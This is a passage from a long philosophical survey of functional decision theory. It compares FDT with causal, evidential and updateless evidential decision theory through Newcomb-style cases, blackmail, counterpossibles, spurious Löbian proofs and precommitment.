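Yudkowsky and Soares fault EDT for its advice about the smoking lesion, but Schwarz thinks Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that EDT would give that advice only to an agent in a highly unusual situation. He also disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a follower of EDT who is certain she will perform an act must perform it. The claim assumes that conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero, which many people have denied.

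XOR blackmail is harder to dismiss, since the homeowner need not be ignorant of her own desires. But an evidential theorist can avoid paying by applying her theory to policies. Before any letter arrives, she compares what she should expect if she learned that she was the sort of person who pays with what she should expect if she learned that she was the sort who refuses. Learning either would not change her estimate of the chance of termites, so her expected losses are the ones given above for the two policies, and she refuses. Evaluating policies also leads her to bet on the Yankees, pay the driver who rescued her from the desert, and take one transparent box when both are full.

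This theory is often called updateless EDT. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, not claims about what would be true if a function had a different output. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* separates two questions that FDT combines: whether to choose from an earlier standpoint, and how to suppose that one chooses differently. Its author thinks that EDT combined with a commitment to the earlier standpoint "just works". If so, FDT's advantage over ordinary EDT in XOR blackmail and over both standard theories in the hitchhiker's case comes from its choice of standpoint.

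FDT and updateless EDT still disagree when something other than a prediction of the agent's reasoning links her choice to the outcome. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives the example of a gene strongly correlated with two-boxing. The predictor checks only for the gene and fills the box if the agent lacks it. FDT recommends taking both boxes, while updateless EDT recommends taking one, because learning that you are a one-boxer is good evidence that you lack the gene.

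If the correlation is strong, people who take one box in this case are richer on average than people who take two. Defenders of FDT have to say that this wealth is irrelevant, and they have a good reason, because the gene would be just as common if everybody took both boxes, and everybody would then have an extra $1,000. But Gibbard and Harper dismissed the wealth of one-boxers in the original problem in the same way, saying that the one-boxers had not become rich by choosing well. Comparing wealth does not show which theory is right, because the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining that people choose differently. FDT holds the gene fixed but not the prediction, while CDT holds both fixed.

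### Two measures of success

Schwarz distinguishes two measures of who does better. The first compares agents in the same situation. By this measure, CDT does better in the cases that are supposed to favour FDT, because a person who has received a blackmail threat loses less by paying, and a person who sees a million dollars in a transparent box gains more by taking both boxes. The second measure also counts which situations agents come to face. FDT agents do better by this measure because they seldom receive threats and usually find the box full.

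The transparent boxes show how far the two measures can diverge. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the figures are:

| | Sees a full box | Sees an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | 99% of the time; get $1,000,000 | 1% of the time; get $1,000 | $990,010 |
| CDT agents | 1% of the time; get $1,001,000 | 99% of the time; get $1,000 | $11,000 |

CDT agents get $1,000 more than FDT agents when the box is full and the same amount when it is empty, yet they average $979,010 less. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Similarly, a hospital can have better results than its rival with both mild and severe cases, yet lose a larger share of its patients because it admits more severe cases. To judge the hospitals, we should compare patients who were equally ill on arrival, since neither hospital made them ill. But if a vaccine works by making cases milder, comparing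 equally ill patients would be a mistake because it would hide the benefit.

A disposition is like the vaccine because it affects which box the agent will see, so we should use the overall average to judge which disposition is best to have. An act performed in front of a full box is more like the treatment a patient gets after arriving. It comes too late to causally affect what is in the box, so a causal theorist compares only agents who see the same thing.

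Schwarz accepts that the overall average is worth knowing, because an engineer could use it to choose a decision rule for an agent who should get the most utility over its lifetime. But he doubts that the engineer would always choose FDT. Somebody might be waiting to punish FDT agents, and the engineer could get many of the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. A follower of CDT who would rather ruin her blackmailer than keep her secret will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. Schwarz would build an agent like that for a world like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but almost nobody ever faces that problem.

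In comments from January 2019, he agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He thought a more adequate test was to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, and he expected CDT to win by that test. He admitted that he could not prove his test was better.

Meacham's discussion suggests a way to press the argument without a neutral test. Following Brian Skyrms, he calls a decision rule "self-recommending" if, by its own standard, its followers' behaviour is among the best. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or stray from the rule. Even then, EDT ranks people who always take one transparent box above its own followers, and CDT ranks people who stop after a hundred pieces of Satan's apple above its own. An FDT agent who chooses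 the best policy from the start avoids most such conflicts. This advantage is real but not decisive. Parfit thought that the correct theory of rationality might imply that we should become irrational, and someone who agrees with him will not expect that theory to be self-recommending.

### The exchange of 2026

Bentham's Bulldog revived the dispute over success with several objections to the claim that FDT gets its followers the most utility. He says that academic philosophers will think you silly if you adopt FDT, and that a government might torture people who believe it. He also imagines a predictor who puts a million dollars in a box for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so that two-boxers end up richer. He thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in exactly the same way, since it too ties the agent's winnings to her judgement about a decision problem.

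A defender of FDT can answer that someone could penalize the followers of any theory this way, which is why the claim covers only fair problems. The reversed prize is not fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because it depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, whereas the prize in Newcomb's problem depends on what she would do in that problem itself. The distinction is clear enough, but someone who thinks that only the causal effects of an act matter has no reason to care about it.

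He also claims that followers of EDT do better in the smoking lesion case, since they are less likely to smoke and so will be healthier on average. This would be true only if people with the lesion were less likely to follow EDT. Suppose instead that 10% of the followers of each theory have the lesion, and that smoking is worth $1,000 to everyone. On Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the chance of escaping cancer is then 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.2% in each group. Followers of EDT average $892,000, while FDT agents average $893,000 because they all smoke.

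In his last objection, he grants that it is better on the whole to be disposed to refuse blackmail but, like Parfit, denies that this makes refusing rational. FDT's better average results do not show that he is wrong. In an earlier round of the dispute, a critic said that the man in Procreation could have done better by following CDT. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, answered that following CDT "wasn't an option", since the man was deciding only whether to have children. But a CDT agent who has just received a blackmail threat is likewise deciding only whether to pay, and cannot choose to have been an FDT agent all along.

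*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes, in answer to Bentham's Bulldog and others, that FDT is instead an account of good commitments. If so, we should expect FDT agents to do better on average, and their doing so gives us no reason to replace either standard theory. Yudkowsky and Soares could not accept this, because they offer FDT as the correct account of rational choice.

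In another of Bentham's Bulldog's cases, a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes you only if it expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waking is worth 1,000 units to you and losing the leg takes away 300. If you are disposed to cut it off, you can expect 0.999 × 700 = 699.3 units, and if you are not, you can expect 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. While you are asleep, you therefore have every reason to hope that you have the disposition. But thirty years after waking, you have 1,000 units if you leave your leg alone and 700 if you cut it off. The average of 699.3 includes people who never woke up, and you know that you are not one of them. That average is a reason to cut off your leg only if you should still choose as you would have chosen before you woke. Defenders of FDT think you should,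 but their argument would still have to prove it. More cases in which FDT agents do better on average will not persuade the critics, who already accept the averages.

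## Supposing that a function had a different output

The averages that favour FDT compare how people with different dispositions fare, but an FDT agent chooses by asking what would follow if her own decision function returned one output or another. Only one of those outputs is possible, because a function that returns "one box" for a given input does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. If her function returns "one box", then an agent who asks what would follow from "two boxes" is supposing something that could not have been true.

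Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. On David Lewis's account of conditionals, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and every conditional that begins with A counts as true. Both "if my function returned 'two boxes', box B would be empty" and "if my function returned 'two boxes', box B would be full" are then true, but an FDT agent needs to accept the first and reject the second.

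Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of how to reason about a function having a different output the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though it may well be impossible for it to be false. But nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who has followed the argument for one-boxing is almost certain that her function returns "one box" and still has to consider what would follow if it returned "two boxes".

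Yudkowsky and Soares also draw a comparison with a settled question. They say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties. Mathematicians proved a conditional of this kind in the 1980s and later used it to prove the theorem, by showing that the strange curve a counterexample would produce cannot exist.

They add that CDT has a similar problem. A causal theorist imagines the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 when the sum is 7336. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies this. He says that when causal theorists consider what would happen if you took one box, they imagine that your decision function returned "one box" too. They hold the prediction fixed, which is possible because a fallible predictor can be wrong.

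### Taking the graph as given

The 2017 paper begins with an operator, written true(φ), that would adjust an agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which the sentence φ is true. She could use it to work out how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. FDT would then select the act a that maximises

E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)).

But Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define this operator, and they argue that they do not need to. They give the agent a graph that already records how a change in her function's output would affect everything else, and apply Pearl's *do* operation to it.

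This lets them calculate an answer to Newcomb's problem, but the graph already assumes the disputed claim. Its arrow from the function's output to the prediction means that the prediction would be different if the output were. Someone who doubts this can leave the arrow out, and the same equation then recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill says that without an account of these conditionals, FDT is more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory.

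Even the causal graphs in this literature are less precise than they look. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists tend to treat the graphs as aids to intuition, not as mathematical objects. He proposes replacing them with structural equations, which determine each variable's value from its direct causes and an "error term" that stands for all other influences on it. To suppose that a variable had a different value, you replace its equation with the new value.

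Sjölander's equations represent causal relations, and it is not obvious how to extend them to FDT. Suppose the agent and the predictor each calculate what the agent's function returns. If you delete only the equation for the agent's calculation, the predictor still gets the old answer. To change both answers, you have to represent both calculations with a single variable, which means deciding in advance that they are the same calculation.

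### When everything follows

Schwarz's first worry about FDT is that anything follows from an impossibility. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime, and refute it by deriving a contradiction. In such arguments they accept "if A were the case, B would be" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is absurd. If an FDT agent reasons this way, she can reach absurd conclusions about her options. Suppose her function returns 1 for "one box" and 2 for "two boxes", and that it in fact returns 1. When she supposes that it returns 2, it follows that 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. She can then conclude that if her function returned "two boxes", an empty box would contain a million dollars.

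MacAskill reaches a similar result by trying to picture a world in which the function had a different output. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world in which even one sum came out differently would have either a radically different mathematics or one in which every claim is true. He imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to imagine an ordinary room containing an empty box.

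The same difficulty can lead an agent to get a very easy decision wrong. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. One of its examples is a program that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The program knows its own code and keeps the note it takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

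You would expect it to find no such proof. But let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Then:

1. Suppose that S is provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10, and in ordinary formal logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true.
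3. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this too, because it knows its own code.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can prove S itself.
5. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Every step in this argument is correct, and thinking for longer would not help the program. S is true only because the program acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this argument a "spurious proof". If the program instead acts on the shortest proof it can find about what each note leads to, it takes the $10 in this simple case, but in more complicated cases the shortest proof may also be spurious.

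Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief for agents who reason about themselves, both designed to avoid the trouble that Löb's theorem causes. Such a logic might stop an agent from proving that the $10 is worthless, but she would still need some way to conclude that she would get $10 if she took it. An FDT agent can conclude this directly from a graph that shows her winnings depending on which note her function selects, but somebody has to supply the graph.

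### Coherence and Joyce's theorem

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's numbers would be probabilities, even if we could somehow stop her from deriving absurdities. If she supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she gives that claim a probability of 1. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate anything otherwise. But arithmetic and the definition of her function together entail that it returns "one box", and a coherent agent who is certain of some premises is also certain of what they entail. She must therefore give "one box" a probability of 1 as well. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive outputs would then add up to 2.

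This matters for one of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims for FDT. Philosophers often defend the rule of maximising expected utility with a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as following the rule. In 1999 James Joyce proved a very general one, which covers both CDT and EDT because it leaves open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it also covers FDT, because FDT differs from CDT only in the kind of supposition it uses.

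Schwarz replies that the theorem partly restricts this. It assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something, and he doubts that this holds for FDT. It also assumes that when she supposes an act, she becomes certain that she performs it. In the mechanical blackmail case, an FDT agent who supposes that her output is "refuse" thinks it 99.91% likely that no letter arrives and she has nothing to refuse.

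An FDT agent who chooses whole policies can meet the second of these conditions. If she supposes that her policy is to refuse whenever she is threatened, then on that supposition she certainly has this policy, whether or not anyone threatens her. But if her function actually selects a different policy, she is still supposing something impossible, so the doubt about coherence remains. If Schwarz is right about Joyce's representation theorem, FDT's defenders cannot use it to justify maximising expected utility in the way they recommend. That would not refute FDT, and Schwarz does not insist that a decision theory must have a representation theorem.

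### The function's other outputs

Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but a function's output is not an event and doesn't happen at any time. So Schwarz says it is unclear what the agent should hold fixed when she supposes that the output is different, including whether she should hold fixed what the function returns in other decision problems.

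As an invented example, suppose an FDT agent is leaving a restaurant she will never visit again. Nobody has predicted whether she will tip, and she would rather keep her $20. Her decision function also returns "pay" for the hitchhiker in the city. If supposing that she keeps the $20 also changes that output to "keep the money", then keeping the $20 seems to bring a large risk of dying in some future desert, so she would tip the waiter because of what she does in an entirely different situation.

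Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the gym depends on her not holding all her other outputs fixed. Next week's decision has a different date and perhaps different weather, so its input is not exactly the same as today's. Skipping today is a reason to expect her to skip next week only if the two outputs change together. She therefore needs a rule for which of her outputs change together, and nobody has provided one.

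Choosing a whole policy avoids the question of which outputs to hold fixed, because a policy specifies the output for every input. The agent must still work out what would follow if the function had a different table of outputs, and this is no less impossible than a single output being different.

### Which systems compute the function

Even with a perfect theory of counterpossibles, an agent would still need to know where in the world her function is being computed. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The foreign calculator may work out the sum and then reverse its sign, or people in that country may use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, in which case the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just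 two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their displays. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her. FDT would then recommend taking one box under one interpretation of the predictor's symbols and two boxes under another.

This example is less damaging than it looks. Whatever the minus sign means, both calculators would have displayed something else if the sum had been different. Similarly, reading the symbols of the predictor's machine differently does not change the cases in which it leads the predictor to fill box B. An FDT agent needs to know how the contents of the box vary with the agent's output, and that does not depend on whether the machine's algorithm counts as the same as the agent's or as its mirror image.

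MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes something only if its physical states correspond to the steps of the computation. With enough freedom to choose the correspondence, we can match a complicated system to a great many computations. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. If it did, she could not suppose that the function had a different output without also supposing that the economy was different, and this could affect the value of the outcome far more than the boxes do.

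A defender of FDT could reply that a system computes the function only if it would also have given the right results for other inputs. The economy presumably would not have, since it matches the function by accident, but a competent predictor's model would have. This reply rules out the most far-fetched cases, but it does not settle how rough a model can be and still count as computing the function. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post that proposes avoiding logically impossible suppositions, also leaves this problem unsolved. The post points out that its proposal did not create the problem, since an FDT agent already has to identify where her function is being computed.

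### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill's discontinuity objection begins with a physical process S, something like the lesion in the smoking case. S tends to make people take one box, and it also causes money to appear in box B. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that S leads to the money only because somebody examines S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to recommend one box in this case, because somebody has made a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that this difference should matter so much. He also asks about the cases in between, where the person who examines S only partly understands what she is doing.

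Defenders of FDT need not accept this description of their view. Levinstein and Soares recommend taking both boxes when the predictor looks only at eye colour, and they could say the same about one that looks only at S. Demski suggested this kind of reply to MacAskill, who thinks it concedes too much. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. Most real predictions are more like this than like a simulation, so FDT would recommend two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill doubts that people who favour one box do so because they think the predictor has simulated them.

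His second version of the objection, which this reply does not answer, uses a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full model of the agent. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the beginning of the series and one box at the end, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse its recommendation.

Still, any theory that compares expected values will sometimes reverse its recommendation after a tiny change. EDT does so in Newcomb's problem when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. This is harmless because the two options are almost equally good at that point. FDT's reversal would be harmless too if dependence came in degrees. Suppose that changing the output from "two boxes" to "one box" raises the chance of a full box by k. Then one-boxing gains k × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is better when k is above 0.001. If k rises smoothly from 0 to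 0.98 along the series, the value of one-boxing rises smoothly too. The objection works only if a process either computes the agent's function or doesn't, with no degrees in between, because k would then jump from 0 to 0.98 in one step.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for weaker and stronger dependence, but to assign a value to k they would need the missing measure of similarity between algorithms.

Neal defends CDT with a similar series of cases, which starts with a lesion that affects the desire to smoke, continues with one that affects a person's decision rule, and ends with Newcomb's problem. He recommends smoking in both lesion cases and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and asks anyone who disagrees to say in which case CDT first gives the wrong recommendation. He thinks that FDT should also recommend smoking when the lesion affects the decision rule, because the choices of other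 people with the same decision function make no difference to the agent. If so, a defender of FDT has to find the relevant change between that case and Newcomb's problem.

### Conditioning on the output

In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that some of its supporters hope for. Instead of intervening on the output of her function, the agent would condition on it, choosing the act a that maximises

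E(V | FDT(P, x) = a).

She could do this while she was still unsure what her function would return, much as a mathematician assigns probabilities to an open conjecture. She would not need a graph. But if she worked out the answer before she finished comparing her options, the other outputs would have probability zero, and she could no longer condition on them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has yet defined conditional probabilities for false logical sentences.

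She might hope to avoid this by never becoming quite certain of her output. Demski and Garrabrant explain why a little uncertainty is not enough. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits. Conditional on going right, she is probably malfunctioning, which would have many other bad results. She therefore goes left every time, even if the right-hand path is better. Her conditional probability is well defined, but it reflects the effects of a fault rather than the merits of the path.

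If the agent occasionally chose at random, she could learn from experience what each act leads to. But a random act can have different results from a deliberate one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent interviews for a job as a security guard with an employer who is an excellent judge of character. The employer cannot foresee a random theft, or may forgive it as a single lapse, so the agent learns that stealing benefits her. If she then decided to steal whenever she could, the employer would see this in the interview and not hire her.

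Conditioning on the output also weakens the case for treating FDT as a third option distinct from CDT and EDT. If the predictor checks only for a gene correlated with two-boxing, an agent who conditions on her output may take one box, as a follower of updateless EDT would.

### Reinterpreting the impossible supposition

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek replies more directly to Schwarz, although he is himself a causal decision theorist. He notes that philosophers have developed several accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones, so that a conditional with an impossible "if" clause can be false. Others extend causal models to include mathematical facts. Kocurek favours a third approach, on which supposing an impossibility means considering a different interpretation of the words used to state it. If you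 suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 3159, for example, you might be interpreting "+" as a slightly different operation, so no sum has to have a different answer in any world.

Kocurek uses this idea to show how the agent's probabilities could remain coherent. He distinguishes the logical words the agent uses in her own reasoning from those theorists use to describe her. An agent who supposes a contradiction may accept both a sentence and what she calls its negation. But if she uses "not" in an unusual sense, the two sentences do not exclude each other in the theorist's sense, and their probabilities need not add up to 1. The laws of probability still hold for the theorist's "not". His approach also prevents everything from following from the supposition, because a conclusion can be false under an interpretation that makes the supposition true.

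This answers Schwarz's doubt about coherence, but not his other point, about Joyce's theorem, that supposing an output need not make the agent certain of her act. It also doesn't tell her which interpretation to use. When her function returns "two boxes", the predictor leaves box B empty under some interpretations, while the box is full under others. Kocurek says context determines which interpretations are reasonable, and accepts that this leaves part of the problem unsolved. He suggests artificial agents might learn which dependencies to rely on by finding out which bring them the most utility. But causal theorists and defenders of FDT disagree about whether to measure utility from before or after the prediction, so they could train such agents to rely on different dependencies.

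### Supposing that one is a different agent

The remaining repairs replace the impossible supposition with a possible one. In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is possible. She works out how well she would do with each function on a list of alternatives, and acts as the best one would. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the function she actually uses, so if she imagines only that she now uses another one, the prediction stays the same. To make it change, Yudkowsky and Soares say, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts it as if it behaved like the other one. This brings back the impossible supposition, so they reject the variant.

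The agent could instead imagine that she had used the other function all along, so that the predictor studied that one. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss this option, but Schwarz suggests something similar when he asks why the agent should not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, whether or not they follow FDT, so being one of them is not impossible. Schwarz suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they assume that the agent is certain she follows FDT and hold this fixed whatever else she supposes.

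Kocurek explains the difference as an ambiguity. "If the prime minister were taller" can mean that the person who now holds the office would be taller, or that a taller person would hold it. Similarly, "if my decision algorithm returned 'two boxes'" can refer to the function the agent actually uses, or to whatever function she would then be using. On the first reading, the supposition is impossible, because that function could not have returned anything else. Kocurek thinks the second reading suits nearly everyone, because people do not know which function describes their deliberation. The first matters only to an agent who is certain which function she uses, and who would stay certain of it while supposing that it returned something else. He thinks this might be true of someone after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or of an artificial agent with access to its own source code.

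With this reading, an agent can avoid contradictions and keep her probabilities coherent, but she still has to decide how many of her other choices change when she imagines being a different kind of agent. According to Kocurek, she arguably gets the results FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. She also avoids the problem in Schwarz's Procreation case. If the man had been the kind of person who stays childless, his father would have been no different, so the man can stay childless without imagining that he was never born. In Bomb, however, she takes the Left box, because the predictor would have left it empty for the kind of agent who takes Left.

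But this makes FDT a theory about dispositions. The agent evaluates an act by asking how she would have fared as the kind of person who performs it, much as she would under Gauthier's early view or Fisher's theory. Levinstein and Soares had ruled out this reading. Conditioning on the output and Kocurek's treatment of impossible suppositions both avoid this consequence, because in both the agent still asks about the function she actually uses.

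The two kinds of supposition can lead to different choices in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent's twin lives on the far side of the universe and came to use the same decision function independently, like the calculator that aliens built. If the agent had been a different kind of person, nothing about the twin would have changed, so this supposition gives her no reason to cooperate. It is hard to see why she should assume that the two would still have been alike, since they have no shared history to explain the likeness. If she supposes instead that the function they share had a different output, the twin's choice changes along with hers, and she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need the second supposition to keep this result, even though it is impossible for the function to have a different output.

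## Whether an agent can choose a disposition at the moment of acting

Yudkowsky and Soares intend FDT for agents who have made no preparations. They write that an agent who follows FDT does not need to bind herself, because she can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". This assumes that an agent who never bound herself can still choose, when the time comes, as if she had.

All sides accept that followers of CDT and EDT would commit themselves to taking only one box if they knew in advance that they would face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They prefer a theory that makes precommitment unnecessary, because real precommitment takes foresight and often money, and nobody can arrange it for every predictor they might meet.

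The word "predictably" matters because an agent has to be predictable before the predictor examines her, and a causal theorist agrees that this is worth arranging. The agent acts afterwards, when her act can no longer affect the prediction. Whether the inference works depends on what adopting a disposition "on the fly" involves. The agent might adopt the disposition in advance or at the moment she has to act, or she might adopt none and just judge her act by asking which policy is best.

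### Adopting a disposition in advance

People cultivate dispositions all the time, and CDT recommends doing so whenever the effects are good enough. So if an agent can rewrite how she makes decisions, CDT advises her to stop following CDT in future problems, but to keep following it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point, citing earlier work by Arntzenius and by Soares and Fallenstein.

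Suppose that on Monday a follower of CDT can change how she will decide later. One predictor examined her on Sunday, and another will examine her on Tuesday. On Friday she will face a pair of boxes from each. If she becomes disposed to take one box from the Tuesday predictor, she raises the chance that its box is full from 1% to 99%, and her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. If she becomes disposed to take one box from the Sunday predictor, she gives up $1,000 without changing what it has already done. CDT therefore advises her on Monday to become disposed to take one box from the Tuesday predictor and both from the Sunday predictor.

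On Friday the agent will treat two identical pairs of boxes differently because of a date. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They see merit in a theory that can be used to identify its own flaws, but they think a theory that recommends abandoning itself as soon as possible is unlikely to be the correct account of rational choice.

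This criticism seems too strong. CDT recommends the change for its effects, just as it would recommend Schelling's drug to the man facing a robber, and it does not recommend that she treat the Sunday boxes differently. A causal theorist can also explain why the date matters, since a disposition that the agent acquires on Monday can influence what a predictor finds on Tuesday, but not what one found on Sunday.

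In Meacham's case, the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born, so she has no chance to prepare. An FDT agent still takes one box if the predictor foresaw how she would deliberate. FDT therefore cannot depend on agents adopting dispositions in advance.

### Adopting a disposition when the act is due

Taken literally, "on the fly" suggests that an agent standing in front of the boxes notices that one-boxers do better and turns herself into one. She may be able to do this, since people sometimes change suddenly, but the change itself does not gain her anything. If the predictor foresaw it, she was already disposed to end up taking one box. If the predictor did not, box B is probably empty, and she has given up $1,000 for nothing.

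A reader of Schwarz's blog suggested in 2020 that the benefit in such cases comes from other people thinking you irrational. Schwarz agreed, but replied in the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory* that these agents would also be better off if they "actually were (and had always been) irrational". An agent who becomes irrational at the last moment cannot make it true that she had always been irrational.

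CDT recommends that an agent change her disposition at the last minute only if the change will help on later occasions, for example because another predictor will examine her next week. FDT doesn't require such a change either. An agent who follows FDT considers different outputs of the decision function she already has, and finishing the calculation doesn't give that function a new output.

Being able to adopt dispositions at will would also be of limited use, because an agent who could do so could presumably drop them at will too. A hitchhiker who makes herself disposed to pay while in the desert could make herself disposed to keep the money once she reaches the city, and a driver who judges character well would foresee this. Binding herself helps because it removes her freedom to reconsider.

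Yudkowsky and Soares answer this by asking whether an FDT agent holding the mechanical blackmailer's letter would like to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. She would not, because when she imagines FDT with such exceptions, she also imagines blackmailers targeting her more often. As far as they know, FDT agents never want to abandon the theory in a fair problem. Such an agent is free to reconsider, but reaches the same conclusion each time. This is a good answer for someone firmly convinced of FDT, but a weaker one for someone unsure which theory is right, since she may find CDT more persuasive when there is $1,000 in front of her.

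### The late convert

Suppose a predictor examines an agent on Monday, while she still follows CDT. On Wednesday she reads the case for FDT and accepts it, and on Thursday she faces Newcomb's problem. Should she take one box or two?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss such a person, but their equation suggests an answer. On Thursday she intervenes on the output of FDT, given her present beliefs. If the predictor modelled only her old way of deciding, it never calculated that output or anything that depends on it. Her graph has no arrow from the output to the prediction, so the chance of a full box is the same whichever output she supposes. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, and FDT itself recommends it. The nearest published claim is MacAskill's argument that FDT recommends two-boxing whenever the predictor neither runs the agent's algorithm nor represents it.

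But a better predictor might have foreseen on Monday that she would read about FDT, accept it and reason as she does now. The prediction would then depend on her present deliberation, and she should take one box. She may not know which kind of predictor she faces. Let m be the probability that it foresaw her conversion and modelled her new deliberation with 99% accuracy, and suppose that otherwise the prediction does not depend on that deliberation. Choosing one box then raises the chance of a full box by 0.98 × m. This is worth $980,000 × m to her and costs $1,000, so she should take one box if m is above about 0.1%.

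Most converts should therefore take one box, because they could rarely be so sure that the predictor had missed their conversion. But the predictor's overall accuracy does not prove that it foresaw the conversion. If fewer than one person in a hundred converts, a predictor could be wrong about every convert and still be right about 99% of people.

A follower of CDT who rewrote herself on Monday and a person who converted to FDT on Wednesday can choose differently in the same Newcomb problem. The CDT follower's choice depends on when the predictor examined her, while the convert's depends on what it modelled. The convert may therefore take one box from a predictor who died before she was born and two from one who examined her yesterday. Converting to FDT does not change earlier predictions, so it benefits her only if the predictor had already anticipated the reasoning she is now going through.

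### Judging the act by the best policy

The agent can also act without adopting any disposition. She asks which policy is best, finds the act it assigns to her situation and performs it. (In the simpler version of FDT, she asks which single output is best.) The hitchhiker in the city, for example, can walk to a cash machine and hand over $1,000, whatever her disposition was in the desert. Like someone following Meacham's rule, she needs no earlier commitment. The binding assumption is coherent on this reading, and FDT needs no stronger version of it.

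Kavka argued that nobody can intend to drink the toxin because the agent has no reason to drink it. If the merits of a policy are a reason to carry it out, the agent does have a reason, and Kavka's explanation fails. But a causal theorist will deny that a policy's merits are a reason to carry it out. She can agree that paying is the best policy for hitchhikers and that this hitchhiker is able to pay, and still think that the hitchhiker should keep her money.

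The dispute is then about how to judge an act, and the argument from precommitment assumes an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the action itself is what matters in practice, and that agents who predictably act as they would have precommitted to act tend to get rich. They add that this argument has force only because FDT agents get more utility. If so, it gives no independent support to the comparison of averages, which the critics already accept. Defenders of FDT need some further reason to think that the best act must be the one the best policy assigns.

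### Separate verdicts on acts and procedures

MacAskill thinks there is no such reason. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he draws on a distinction between what makes something right and the procedure people should use to achieve it. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play better if she follows rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Likewise, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, while advising people to follow the rule of almost never lying.

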